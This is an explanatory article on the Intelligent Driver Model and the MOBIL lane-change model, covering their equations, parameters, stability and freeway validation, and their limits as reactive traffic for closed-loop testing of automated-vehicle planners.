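# The Intelligent Driver Model and MOBIL as simulated traffic for testing automated driving

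## Why driving software is tested against simulated drivers

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) and MOBIL are mathematical models of how people drive. The IDM, which Martin Treiber, Ansgar Hennecke and Dirk Helbing published in 2000, covers car-following, the control of speed behind another vehicle. It calculates a vehicle's acceleration from its speed, its gap (the bumper-to-bumper distance to the vehicle ahead) and the speed difference between the two vehicles. MOBIL, short for "minimizing overall braking induced by lane change", followed in 2007 and covers lane-changing. It determines whether a driver changes lanes by comparing accelerations before and after the possible change. Both are function-based driver models, which much of the literature calls rule-based, meaning that they compute their output from an explicit, hand-written function of a few measured quantities. Traffic researchers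 built them to study traffic flow, but engineers now also use them to control much of the simulated traffic in which they test automated vehicles.

### What a planner does, and why simulation comes first

The software of an automated vehicle usually works in stages. Perception turns camera images and laser measurements into a list of objects with positions and speeds, prediction estimates where those objects will go, and the planner chooses the vehicle's own path and speed. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes nuPlan, a public benchmark for planners. In nuPlan, the planner outputs a series of future positions and headings, and a controller converts these into motion that a real car could carry out. Some newer systems combine all the stages in one neural network, which still has to choose a path and a speed. Testers call the vehicle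 that the planner controls the ego vehicle. Every other simulated vehicle is a traffic agent.

Road driving alone cannot show that a planner is safe, because serious crashes are too rare. *The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry* (2019) reproduces the best-known calculation, by the RAND Corporation, which starts from a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If deaths occur at random at a rate r, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn), which at this rate falls to 5% at about 275 million miles. A fleet would have to drive that far without a death before its operator could state, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher than 1.09. Estimating the rate to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles. German crash statistics lead to a similar order of magnitude. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang,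 Guo and colleagues, 2023) cites a figure of 6.62 billion test kilometres to prove that an automated vehicle is about twice as good as human drivers.

Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis in US cities, counted 270 million autonomous miles by September 2026, roughly RAND's smaller number. Those miles took years, so no developer can drive that far to test each new version of a planner.

Simulated driving is cheap, and simulated crashes hurt nobody. Engineers can also change one line of the planner and rerun exactly the same situation. Geller, Becker and colleagues (2026) explain in *Integration of an Agent Model into an Open Simulation Architecture* that, for these reasons, simulation is often the first stage of testing, and only selected cases go on to a real environment. In February, Waymo (2026) reported that it had driven billions of miles in simulation, when its cars had covered nearly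 200 million miles on roads. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The rules require manufacturers to demonstrate their systems through simulation, track testing and real-world trials, using virtual tools that meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

In the simplest test of driving software, called open-loop, the planner receives a recorded situation and proposes a path, and the tester measures how far that path lies from the one the human driver took. The test penalizes a planner for staying in its lane where the human changed lanes, even if staying was just as good. The car never follows the proposed path, so the planner's small errors cannot accumulate as they would on the road. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov et al., 2025) cites several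 studies in which open-loop results did not correlate with real driving performance.

In closed-loop simulation, the planner's proposal moves the car, and the planner then has to deal with the scene that its own action has changed. This is much closer to real driving. But a recording can't show what the driver behind would have done if the ego vehicle had braked at a point where it didn't. The simulator therefore has to generate a response for every nearby vehicle, many times per simulated second.

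### Log replay, driver models and learned traffic

Suppose the ego vehicle has to join a motorway from a slip road. In the nearest motorway lane, car A is slightly ahead and car B follows 60 metres behind A. The ego vehicle has to merge between them. In the original recording, a human driver did so promptly, but the planner under test hesitates and merges two seconds later.

Log replay moves each traffic agent along its recorded path at the recorded times, whatever the ego vehicle does. Suppose the recording shows a human driver merging in front of car B, and the planner now drives the merging car. If the ego vehicle merges later than the human did, B can drive into it from behind, because the replayed B does not react to it. Log replay can also favour the planner. If B's real driver slowed down to let the human in, the replayed B slows down too, and a gap opens regardless of what the planner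 does.

These phantom collisions are common. *NuPlan* (2021), the first paper on the benchmark, cited earlier work in which the vast majority of interventions in closed-loop simulation happened because the other vehicles did not react, for instance when one of them drove into the ego vehicle. In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran four planners through the same scenes under replay and again with traffic that could brake. Under replay, 39 to 47% of runs ended in a collision, mostly through no fault of the planner. Almost all the collisions that were not the planner's fault were rear-end collisions, and only 6% of them followed hard braking by the ego vehicle. When the other vehicles could brake, the number of runs with such collisions fell from 195 to 9 out of 656.

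The number of runs with collisions that *were* the planner's fault rose from 113 to 139. In the abstract, Li and colleagues take this to mean that replay under-counts a planner's own errors, but the confidence interval for the difference includes zero, so the rise may be due to chance. In the braking traffic, each vehicle kept to its recorded path and speed until something blocked it, and then the IDM controlled its braking. Li and colleagues did not test whether the resulting behavior resembles real driving.

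A function-based driver model uses the recording only for the first moment, then computes what each vehicle does next. In nuPlan's version, B starts at its recorded position and speed, follows the centre of its lane and takes its acceleration from the IDM. While the ego vehicle is still on the slip road, it does not affect B, because it is not the vehicle ahead of B. When the ego vehicle crosses into the lane, the gap in B's equation drops from 60 metres to perhaps 15, and B brakes, possibly hard.

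Accounts of this behaviour differ, mostly about timing. Wang and colleagues illustrate car-following models with a vehicle that makes room for a merging ego vehicle. Hagedorn and colleagues criticise IDM traffic for ignoring an attempted lane change and then braking too hard when the other car merges anyway. *A Driver-Vehicle Model for ADS Scenario-based Testing* (Queiroz, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) lists responses to merge attempts among the things that models of this class cannot represent. B does make room, but only after the ego vehicle has merged in front of it. With a lane-changing model such as MOBIL, B can also move to the next lane when the ego vehicle ahead of it is slow.

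A learned traffic agent gets its behaviour from recorded driving or from reinforcement learning, in which a program uses trial and error to increase a numerical reward. SMART, the model that Hagedorn and colleagues used in place of the IDM, works somewhat like a language model. It divides motion into a vocabulary of half-second pieces and predicts each vehicle's next piece from the road layout and the recent movement of all road users in the scene. Since the scene includes the ego vehicle, B may ease off while the ego vehicle is still on the slip road, or it may speed up and close the gap, depending on what drivers in similar recordings tended to do.

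Learning simulated drivers from recorded traffic may well be the best choice for realism, but Queiroz and colleagues observe that most datasets cover common situations and rarely contain driver mistakes or near-crashes. Learned drivers can also be hard to control. Queiroz and colleagues note that a tester cannot freely give new goals or driving styles to the agents of TrafficSim, a hybrid model that combines learning from recorded traffic with hand-written common-sense rules. Reinforcement learning offers one way to set the driving style. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained one network whose inputs include ten reward weights, and they obtained cautious, normal and aggressive drivers by changing those weights.

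Popular simulators still typically move other vehicles with simple rule-based models or replayed recordings, according to Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*.

### Reproducing traffic flow and opposing a planner

Whether the IDM's late braking in the merge is a defect depends on what the simulation is for. *Improving Automated Driving through POMDP Planning with Human Internal States* (2020) describes the IDM as a simple model for "microscopic" simulation, which moves each vehicle individually to study the traffic they form together. A road engineer uses such a simulation to estimate how many cars per hour a motorway carries, where a jam starts and how fast it spreads backwards. The results are averages over hundreds or thousands of vehicles. If B brakes half a second too late and a little too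 hard, the error may well have no noticeable effect on those averages, and a fast model with few parameters suits the engineer's purpose.

A planner under test interacts with B alone, so the half second can decide whether the merge succeeds. Rahmani and colleagues similarly find that the IDM and MOBIL capture important aggregate phenomena but poorly reproduce how much individual drivers vary and adapt. Good agreement with traffic counts is therefore weak evidence that a model is suitable for testing a planner.

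A good opponent must also do more than drive realistically. *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity* (2025) says adversarial testing aims to expose hidden weaknesses in a planner's decisions through challenging or unexpected situations. Ordinary drivers produce few of these per hour. A tester may want B to close the space at a particular moment with a time gap of 0.8 seconds, and then to do the same with 0.7. Queiroz and colleagues argue that traffic simulation models are poorly suited to this because their designers built them to drive independently and without collisions. In their view, even the most realistic traffic is unsuitable if the agents do not reliably reach the situation the tester specified.

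Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) argue in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* that simulated drivers must above all behave as intended, whether the tester is comparing planners or looking for conditions in which they fail. An agent that crashes by accident adds noise to the test, and the tester can no longer tell whether the agent or the planner was at fault.

### Interpretable models and complex scenarios

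This kind of control is the main argument for function-based models, and writers usually express it by calling the models interpretable. For a tester, a driver model is interpretable if a person can tell from its parameters why a vehicle acted as it did and can predict the effect of changing one of them.

The IDM's desired time gap, T, is how many seconds behind the leader a driver wants to stay. At 30 metres per second, raising T from 1 second to 1.5 adds 15 metres to the distance the simulated driver aims for, which anyone can work out before running the simulation. MOBIL's politeness factor, p, sets how much weight a driver gives to other drivers' loss of acceleration compared with its own gain. At p = 0, it ignores their loss. The SMART model in the experiments of Hagedorn and colleagues has 7 million parameters, and nobody can say what changing one of them would do to B. Distelzweig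 and colleagues use ten reward weights whose effects are partly predictable. The weights have names and a known direction, but the only way to find out how hard an "aggressive" B brakes is to run it.

The definition is based on Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), which separates several meanings of the word. One is that a person can step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, and another is that each input and parameter has an intuitive explanation. Lipton also warned that rules do not guarantee either property, since an unwieldy list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Hagedorn and colleagues call the IDM and MOBIL approach simple and interpretable, but they add that in practice programmers surround the equations with further rules for right of way, traffic lights and acceptable gaps. With these additions, the simulated driver as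 a whole may be hard to interpret even if the equations are readable.

"Complex" also needs a careful definition, because it is easily confused with "crowded" or "dangerous". A test scenario is complex if a planner must anticipate what other road users will do, or negotiate with them, to pass it. A leader that brakes suddenly on an otherwise empty road is dangerous, but the planner only has to react quickly. A dense queue in which the ego vehicle only has to keep its place is crowded but demands even less. Distelzweig and colleagues show why the distinction matters. On nuPlan's most widely used set of scenarios, a simple planner scored clearly higher than several leading learned planners by following its lane, trying 15 IDM-based speed plans and checking them for collisions.

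A harder test uses scenes from real recordings in which other vehicles' paths cross that of the ego vehicle, a collision comes within three seconds, or many vehicles are close by. The selection method halves a scene's score if the goal requires no turn or lane change. These criteria measure only the recorded scene, and the rest of the difficulty depends on how the traffic agents behave. The merge between A and B looks complex on any such measure, but if B always brakes for whatever enters its lane, a planner can pass the test by pushing in and relying on B to brake.

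## 2000: the Intelligent Driver Model and what it assumes about following a car

When car B brakes for a vehicle that has merged in front of it, the IDM sets its deceleration. The physicists Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing introduced this model in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* to simulate the jams they studied on German freeways. A year earlier they had simulated traffic as a kind of gas, and that model predicted five kinds of congestion behind a bottleneck such as an on-ramp. A short jam could stay at the bottleneck or travel backwards through the traffic. A jam could also grow into a long queue, in which the cars crawl steadily, speed up and slow down in waves, or alternate between stopping and driving freely. The outcome depended mainly on how many cars arrived per hour and how much capacity the bottleneck took away. The three physicists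 wanted to know whether real freeways show the same five kinds, and whether a model of individual cars produces them too.

A model of individual cars also had the practical advantage that its output could be compared directly with road data. Induction loops in the road record cars as they pass, and a programmer can put virtual loops in the simulation to produce the same kind of readings.

### What was wrong with the earlier models

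Car-following models had existed for about fifty years, and Treiber and colleagues criticised each family. In many of the early models, a driver responds only to the difference in speed from the car ahead, and brakes harder the faster the gap closes. On an empty road there is no car ahead, so the driver never accelerates to a desired speed. A driver one metre behind a lorry, travelling at exactly the lorry's speed, doesn't brake either, because the speed difference is zero.

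Newell's model of 1961 solved both problems by having the driver adopt a speed suited to the gap within a reaction time of about a second. Cars in this model do not collide, but they accelerate at up to 30 m/s², roughly three times the acceleration of gravity. The optimal velocity model of Bando and colleagues (1995) spreads the adjustment over a longer time. Realistic adjustment times run from about 10 seconds in a city to 40 on a freeway, but with typical settings the cars crash unless the time is below 0.9 seconds, and times that short bring back the unrealistic accelerations. Treiber and colleagues traced the crashes to the model ignoring the speed difference between a car and the one ahead. Without it, a driver 50 metres behind a stationary car does the same as a driver 50 metres behind a moving one.

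Gipps (1981) and later Krauss instead limited each car to a speed from which it could still stop safely. Their models produce plausible driving and no accidents. Treiber and colleagues objected that, without added random fluctuations, the models lose the instabilities that make jams form. This objection may have been too sweeping. Treiber and Kesting simulate a simplified Gipps model with no random element in a later textbook chapter, *Car-Following Models based on Driving Strategies*, and small disturbances at an on-ramp grow into stop-and-go waves. Their complaint there is instead that the acceleration jumps between three fixed values, which makes the driving look robotic. Detailed models such as Wiedemann's avoided many of these faults but needed many parameters.

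### The equation and its parameters

With v for the car's own speed, s for the gap and Δv for the speed difference, which is positive when the car is closing in, the acceleration is:

dv/dt = a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

The quantity s\* is the desired gap, which changes from moment to moment:

s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Everything else is a parameter. The table gives the values that Treiber and colleagues used in 2000, beside the highway values in the textbook.

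| Symbol | Meaning | Treiber and colleagues | Treiber and Kesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₀ | desired speed | 120 km/h (33.3 m/s) | 120 km/h |
| T | desired time gap | 1.6 s | 1.0 s |
| s₀ | gap kept at a standstill | 2 m | 2 m |
| a | maximum acceleration | 0.73 m/s² | 1.0 m/s² |
| b | comfortable deceleration | 1.67 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² |
| δ | acceleration exponent | 4 | 4 |

The square bracket contains 1, which stands for full acceleration, minus a speed term and a gap term. The speed term rises with the car's speed relative to the desired speed, and the gap term rises as the actual gap shrinks relative to the desired one. The car holds its speed when the two terms add up to 1 and brakes when they add up to more. Because the gap term is a square, halving the actual gap quadruples the term.

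The desired gap has a steady part, s₀ + vT, and a part that depends on how fast the car is approaching the one ahead. The original formula contains one more term, s₁√(v/v₀), which Treiber and colleagues set to zero because they wanted every parameter in the model to have an intuitive meaning.

Later versions prevent s\* from falling below s₀. Without this limit, if the leader is pulling away fast enough, the closing-in part becomes a large negative number and makes s\* negative. The model then squares s\*, which makes it positive, so the follower brakes hard for a car that is moving away.

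To run the model, a simulator computes each vehicle's acceleration, holds it constant for a short time step, updates the vehicle's speed and position, and repeats. According to *The Intelligent-Driver Model and its Variants*, an online guide, any step below half a second gives essentially the same result. The programmer can simulate a red light without an extra equation by placing a stationary virtual vehicle of zero length at the stop line and removing it when the light turns green. The model requires so little computation that, in 2000, an ordinary workstation could simulate about 100,000 vehicles in real time.

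### The four driving regimes

Treiber and colleagues describe four situations in which one part of the equation dominates. In the simplest, a free road, the gap is so large that its term vanishes, and the acceleration falls from a at a standstill to zero at the desired speed. The exponent δ controls how this decline is spread over the speed range. With δ = 4, a car still has 94% of its full acceleration at half its desired speed and 34% at nine tenths. With δ = 1, the decline would start at once, and with a very large δ, the car would accelerate at almost full strength until it neared its desired speed. With the parameter values from 2000, a car needs about 45 seconds to get from 0 to 100 km/h. Average cars can do it in 10 to 20 seconds, but Treiber and colleagues regarded 45 seconds as typical of everyday driving.

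The second regime is steady following, in which the car keeps the same speed as its leader. It would be natural to expect the gap to equal the desired gap, and in slow traffic it nearly does. At higher speeds it does not, because the speed term has already used up part of the bracket. Setting the acceleration and the speed difference to zero gives the equilibrium gap:

sₑ = (s₀ + vT) / √(1 − (v/v₀)^δ)

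For a car at 25 m/s whose driver would like to go 33.3 m/s, the desired gap is 2 + 25 × 1.6 = 42 metres. The speed ratio is 0.75, and its fourth power is about 0.32. Subtracting that from 1 leaves 0.68, whose square root is about 0.83. Dividing 42 by 0.83 gives an equilibrium gap of about 51 metres, so the car follows at roughly two seconds, longer than the 1.6 seconds set by T. At 30 m/s the desired gap is 50 metres and the equilibrium gap is about 85 metres.

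At 30 m/s, adding half a second to T widens the actual gap by about 26 metres, although the simulated driver aims for only 15 more. Treiber and Kesting consider this discrepancy a fault, because near the desired speed T loses its meaning as the desired time gap. In their improved version of the model, the car at 25 m/s would settle at a gap of 42 metres.

In the third regime, the car is much too close to its leader but moving at about the same speed. Treiber and colleagues simulated a car at 40.5 km/h with a gap of 10 metres, where the equilibrium gap would be 20. The desired gap is twice the actual one, so the gap term equals 4 and the car first brakes at about 2.2 m/s². It then drops back smoothly to 20 metres. When they raised b from 1.67 to 10 m/s², the car overshot and oscillated around the right distance before settling. The gap term also causes the hard braking after a cut-in.

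In the fourth regime, the simulated car approaches a much slower or stationary vehicle. The model is called "intelligent" because of this regime, which also determines whether the car can crash.

### How the model brakes, and why it does not crash

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle, so that the speed difference equals its own speed. If the closing-in part of s\* is large, the rest of the equation hardly matters and can be dropped for the moment. What remains is a deceleration of a · (v² / (2s√(ab)))². The parameter a cancels, and the expression becomes

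deceleration = (v²/2s)² / b

The quantity in brackets, v²/2s, is the lowest constant deceleration that prevents a collision, because it brings the car to rest exactly at the obstacle. Treiber and Kesting call it the kinematic deceleration. In the model, the car brakes at the kinematic deceleration multiplied by the ratio of that deceleration to b, the comfortable deceleration. The car therefore brakes less than necessary when the kinematic deceleration is below b, and more than necessary when it is above b.

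A car travelling at 20 m/s, 200 metres from the obstacle, would need to brake at a constant 400/400 = 1.0 m/s² to stop in time. This is below the comfortable deceleration of 1.67 m/s², and the formula gives 1.0²/1.67, or about 0.6 m/s². At 100 metres, the car would need a constant 2.0 m/s², and the formula gives 2.0²/1.67, or about 2.4 m/s².

In the first case the car brakes less than it needs to, so the necessary deceleration rises as it gets closer, from 1.0 to 1.25 after 100 metres and 1.43 with 50 metres left. In the second case the car brakes harder than it needs to, and the necessary deceleration falls from 2.0 to 1.82 with 50 metres left and 1.74 with 25. Both sequences move towards 1.67. Treiber and Kesting express this in an equation where the necessary, or kinematic, deceleration increases when it is below b and decreases when it is above b. They describe the second case as the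 driver "regaining control".

The same relation explains why the car does not collide. Its speed at any point is √(2s × kinematic deceleration). As the gap s shrinks to zero, the kinematic deceleration approaches b, which is finite, so the speed also falls to zero and the car stops at the obstacle. In the complete equation, the terms s₀ and vT make the braking more cautious, and the car stops about 2 metres short.

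With those terms included in the complete equation, the car 200 metres away brakes at only about 0.2 m/s², because the driver still wants to reach 120 km/h and this partly offsets the braking. At 100 metres, it brakes at about 2.7 m/s².

The exponent 2 in the gap term produces this behaviour. With an exponent of 1, the car would brake at exactly the necessary rate and gain no margin, and with an exponent below 1, it would brake too little when it was already late. *Twenty-Five Years of the Intelligent Driver Model* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) justifies the square by Stevens' power law, a psychological finding about how perceived intensity grows with a stimulus. The law may describe drivers fairly well, but the braking argument is stronger because it shows what goes wrong with a lower exponent.

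A tester who lowers the comfortable deceleration b to get a gentler driver will get one in ordinary approaches, where the braking starts earlier, but that driver will brake harder when something appears at short range. Treiber and Kesting simulate a driver at 54 km/h who is 60 metres from a traffic light when it turns red. Stopping needs about 1.9 m/s². A driver with b = 1 m/s² treats this as an emergency, and the braking term alone gives 3.5 m/s². A driver with b = 4 m/s² starts at about 0.9 m/s² and brakes harder later.

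The proof above also assumes that the car can brake as hard as the equation requires. At 20 m/s and 60 metres from a stationary obstacle, the complete equation gives 8.8 m/s², although constant braking at 3.3 m/s² would be enough. At 30 metres it gives 37 m/s², nearly four times gravity, which no road car can achieve. Treiber and Kesting cap the braking at 8 m/s² in one of their simulations. With that cap, the car can still stop from 30 metres, which requires 6.7 m/s², but not from 20 metres, which requires 10 m/s². Zhou and colleagues say that the model is collision-free as long as the braking required is physically possible. *Limitations and Improvements of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM)* (2021) shows that the equation also gives a negative speed from some unusual starting states, such as a gap already smaller than s₀.

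The collision-free property clearly helped traffic researchers, since a crash on a simulated freeway ruins the run. Treiber and Kesting require it of any good car-following model. They explain that such models describe normal conditions, while accidents almost always come from exceptional mistakes outside the models' intended scope. Zhou and colleagues conclude that this makes the IDM, like any other safe car-following model, unsuitable for evaluating driving safety.

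That conclusion is right for estimating how often crashes happen. It is less damaging for testing a planner, because a simulated collision that the following car could physically have avoided is unlikely to be that car's fault, and Cornelisse and colleagues want this reliability from simulated drivers. But the planner is never tested against a following driver who looks up too late, and it or its developers may come to rely on the car behind to stop.

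### The evidence from the freeways

Treiber and colleagues examined about 100 traffic breakdowns, most of them on German freeways, and found all five predicted kinds of congestion. They traced all but four of the breakdowns to a fixed bottleneck, such as an intersection, a hill or a closed lane.

They then simulated representative cases on sections up to 13 kilometres long. The simulation used the flow and speed measured at the two ends of the section, but no data from the detectors in between, which numbered up to eight. All cars were identical, and all parameters except T kept the values in the table. If drivers keep a longer time gap, fewer of them get through per hour, so a stretch with a higher T acts as a bottleneck.

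On 6 August 1998, an incident closed one lane of the A5 near Frankfurt, and two lanes for a few minutes. The simulation represented the closure by raising the time headway T there from 1.6 to 5 seconds, then gradually lowering it to 2.8 over the 70 minutes the closure lasted. A jam formed immediately and its front stayed at the closure. Traffic crawled steadily close to the front, and waves formed further back. When T returned to 1.6, the front moved upstream at about 15 km/h, as it had on the real road. However, the simulated waves came about every 3 minutes, compared with about every 8 in the real traffic.

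The most convincing case is a hill on the A8 between Munich and Salzburg, which Treiber and colleagues represented by raising T from 1.6 to 1.9 seconds. The simulation produced the jam in the middle of the section, even though its input came from detectors at both ends that recorded free-flowing traffic until about 17:50.

Two other cases required further changes to the simulation. On the A9 near Munich, the simulation produced no breakdown with the measured inflow. Treiber and colleagues reasoned that this freeway carried fewer cars per lane than the A5, and they raised T to 2.2 seconds along the section and 2.5 at the bottleneck. The jam then appeared, with waves every 8 to 10 minutes, compared with about 12 in the real traffic. On the northbound A5, short jams had travelled straight through another jam that stayed in place. Changing T did not give satisfactory results with the measured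 flows, so Treiber and colleagues switched to a constant inflow and created the jams by hand. The simulation then showed the two kinds of jam coexisting. The abstract's claim that the model qualitatively reproduced all observations using the measured boundary conditions overstates the result in this last case.

Even so, it is impressive that one equation with one adjusted parameter produced such different jams. The result is weak evidence about a single driver, as any agreement with traffic counts is, because the data were one-minute averages from detectors about a kilometre apart. Treiber and colleagues also chose the 5-second following time on the A5 to match the measured flow. It represented the effect of a closed lane and the merging around it, not the gap any driver wanted to keep.

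Two of the three physicists, Helbing and Treiber, later wrote with colleagues in *Theoretical vs. Empirical Classification and Prediction of Congested Traffic States* (2009) that a model may be "macroscopically correct" and yet "microscopically wrong", meaning that it can reproduce traffic jams while misrepresenting how individual drivers behave. They recommend comparing models using recordings of individual cars, a test in which the IDM had already done well.

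### When a small disturbance becomes a jam

The simulated jams depend on string instability, which means that a small disturbance grows as it passes back along a line of cars. If the cars are travelling at the same speed and one brakes slightly, each following driver may brake a little more than the one ahead, until eventually someone stops. The disturbance dies out if each driver brakes a little less instead. Traffic flow researchers want a model to be capable of string instability because it occurs in real traffic.

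Helbing and colleagues give a condition for stability that compares how strongly a driver's acceleration responds to the gap, to the driver's own speed, and to the speed difference. The sensitivity to the gap must not exceed the sensitivity to own speed multiplied by the sum of the sensitivity to the speed difference and half the sensitivity to own speed. Roughly, drivers who react strongly to small changes in distance must also react strongly to speed, or they will overcorrect.

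For very slow traffic the condition becomes simple. The gap is then close to s₀. The sensitivity to the gap is 2a/s₀, and the sensitivity to the driver's own speed has the size 2aT/s₀. The sensitivity to the speed difference vanishes, because the closing-in part of s\* contains the speed v as a factor. This leaves

2a/s₀ ≤ ½ · (2aT/s₀)², which simplifies to a ≥ s₀/T²

Zhou and colleagues give the same result as the low-speed limit. With the values of 2000, s₀/T² is 2/1.6², or 0.78 m/s². The maximum acceleration is 0.73 m/s², so the condition narrowly fails. A time gap of 1.66 seconds would have satisfied it. This agrees with the simulations by Treiber and colleagues, in which all congested traffic was unstable at these values. It also explains the pattern behind the lane closure on the A5. A disturbance needs some distance to grow, so the cars near the closure crawled steadily while those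 further back drove in waves.

The model can pass the low-speed test and still be unstable at higher speeds. Helbing and colleagues state that with s₁ = 0 it is stable at all densities once a exceeds s₀/T², but their general condition contradicts this for the parameter values published in 2000. With a raised to 0.8 m/s², just above the threshold, and a speed of 10 m/s, the sensitivity to the gap is 0.088 and the other side of the inequality is 0.065, so disturbances still grow. Similarly, *L2 and L∞ stability analysis of heterogeneous traffic* (2016) reports that at about 11 m/s, with T at 1.6 seconds and b at 1.1 m/s², stability requires a maximum acceleration of roughly 1.1 m/s².

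*Noise-induced stop-and-go traffic dynamics* (Korbmacher, Khound and colleagues, 2025) includes a formula that shows how stability depends on speed. If the standstill gap is neglected and the desired speed is very high, traffic at speed v is stable when (v/a) · (1 − √(a/b)) ≤ T. At 10 m/s, the parameter values from 2000 give 4.6 seconds on the left, well above the T of 1.6 seconds, so traffic is unstable by this formula. A larger b also makes traffic less stable, as Treiber and colleagues reported in 2000. A driver with a large b anticipates less and starts braking later for a slower leader. Zhou and colleagues list a larger b among the changes that improve stability, which seems to be a mistake.

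In practice, a is the main control. Zhou and colleagues say that values above 1.5 m/s² give stable traffic with nearly any plausible choice of the other parameters. The online guide sets a to 0.3 m/s², well below its own realistic range of 0.8 to 2.5 m/s², to make stop-and-go waves form more easily. So a, which has a clear meaning for one car, also determines whether a line of cars will jam. Anyone copying published values into a planner test should check whether they were chosen to produce stable traffic or stop-and-go waves.

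### What the equation assumes about a driver

The simulated driver knows the gap and the speed difference exactly and responds to them without delay. In the merge, B begins to brake in the same time step in which the ego vehicle becomes its leader. A human driver would need about a second to react, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 30 metres. Treiber and colleagues do not present either assumption as a simplification. While criticising an earlier model, they say that reaction delays are short compared with the 10 to 40 seconds in which drivers adapt their speed, which may be why they left the delays out. Treiber and Kesting acknowledge that the simulated driver is closer to adaptive cruise control, the driver-assistance system that keeps a set distance, than to a human driver. They treat reaction times and errors of judgement as extensions to the model.

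The driver also has no memory. Acceleration depends only on the present speed, gap and speed difference, so a driver who has spent an hour in a jam behaves exactly like one who has just arrived. The 2000 paper does not discuss this lack of memory, but Zhou and colleagues mention a later variant with memory, in which drivers adapt to the traffic around them.

The IDM also has no randomness, and this looks deliberate. Treiber and colleagues had criticised the models of Gipps and Krauss for needing random fluctuations to produce jams, and they could show that theirs did not. Determinism is also convenient for testing a planner, because the same situation always leads to the same response. It has been less accurate as a description of drivers. Zhou and colleagues describe experiments with long lines of real cars in which fluctuations in speed grew quickly over the first few vehicles and then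 more slowly, whereas in the IDM they grow slowly at first and then faster.

Korbmacher and colleagues explain stop-and-go waves differently. They took a car-following model that is stable for all parameter values and added random errors to the gap each driver perceives. When the errors were large enough, the model produced waves similar to those in a well-known experiment with 22 cars on a 230-metre circular track. Jams can therefore come from an unstable model without randomness or a stable model with random errors, so the IDM's realistic jams are no evidence that it describes individual drivers correctly.

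The IDM equation allows drivers to differ, since each vehicle has its own v₀, T, a and b. Treiber and colleagues say they made all drivers identical so that they could investigate basic mechanisms with the simplest possible model. They expected that closer agreement with the data would need different types of driver, a nonzero s₁, or both. In one example they mixed 70% cars with 30% trucks, which had a lower desired speed, a lower acceleration and a longer time gap. The online guide likewise describes a pushy driver with a low T and high v₀, a and b. Using only one kind of IDM driver in a test is therefore the tester's choice.

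The remaining assumption is that there is one lane and one leader. This restriction was also deliberate. Treiber and colleagues studied only phenomena for which they considered lane changes unimportant, and they averaged the measurements over all lanes. Their success with the jams suggested that lane changes were indeed unimportant for those phenomena. For the merge, though, this assumption matters most, because no choice of parameters can make B respond to the ego vehicle while the ego vehicle is still on the slip road. Treiber and colleagues expected that some other features of congestion would require several lanes and a mixture of drivers, and they named a multi-lane version of the IDM as a promising way to study them.

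## 2007: MOBIL and what it assumes about changing lanes

In 2007, Treiber and Helbing, two of the three physicists behind the IDM, worked with Arne Kesting to add the lane changes it lacked. The classical way to simulate a lane change was gap acceptance, in which a driver moves over if the spaces ahead and behind in the next lane exceed a critical length. No single length works well, because 30 metres to the car behind is plenty if that car is slower but far too little if it is 10 m/s faster.

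MOBIL compares lanes using the car-following model, which already accounts for both gaps and speeds. The simulator calculates the driver's acceleration in the present lane and in the position the driver would take in the next lane, then compares the two. Georgantas (2016) explains in *Vehicle path and traffic flow optimization via lane changing* that the higher the acceleration in a lane, the closer it is to what the driver would have on an empty road, and the more attractive the lane. The comparison also handles cases that gaps alone cannot settle, such as when the leader in the next lane is further away but slower, and the driver may do better to stay.

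### The two criteria

Call the car that may change lanes c, the car that would end up behind it in the new lane n, and the car behind it in the old lane o. Their present accelerations are a_c, a_n and a_o, and a tilde marks the accelerations that the car-following model predicts for the situation after the change. The safety criterion, as Treiber and Kesting (2010) write it in *An Open-Source Microscopic Traffic Simulator*, is

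ã_n ≥ −b_safe

The new follower must not have to brake harder than b_safe. If this condition fails, the driver stays in lane, however large the advantage of changing. If it holds, the incentive criterion decides:

ã_c − a_c + p · (ã_n − a_n + ã_o − a_o) > Δa_th

The first difference is the driver's own gain. The bracket adds up the effects of the lane change on the two followers. The new follower usually loses because the car moves in front of it, and the old follower usually gains because the car leaves its lane. The politeness factor p sets how much these effects count, and the threshold Δa_th stops the driver from changing lanes for a trivial advantage. Without the threshold, a driver might change back in the next time step.

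With p = 1 and no threshold, a driver changes lanes only if doing so increases the sum of all three cars' accelerations, hence the name "minimizing overall braking induced by lane change." Simulations rarely set p that high. In *Traffic Flow Dynamics*, Treiber and Kesting (2013) compare p = 1 to loving one's neighbour as oneself and consider values around 0.2 sensible. The table compares commonly used values with those in this textbook.

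| Symbol | Meaning | Common value | Treiber and Kesting (textbook) |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | politeness factor | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| b_safe | hardest braking a change may impose | 4 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| Δa_th | smallest worthwhile advantage | 0.2 m/s² | 0.1 m/s² |
| Δa_bias | preference for the right-hand lane | 0.2 m/s² | 0.3 m/s² |

The last parameter, the bias, is for countries where drivers must keep right. *Analyzing Cooperative Lane Change Models for Connected Vehicles* (Khan, Basaras and colleagues, 2014) explains that the simulator adds the bias to the threshold when a driver considers moving left and subtracts it when the driver considers moving right. Treiber and Kesting point out that the bias has to be larger than the threshold. On an empty road both lanes offer the same acceleration, so the advantage of moving right is zero. If threshold and bias are both 0.2, as in the table's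 common values, the rule requires an advantage greater than zero, so a car that has overtaken stays in the left lane until moving right offers some advantage.

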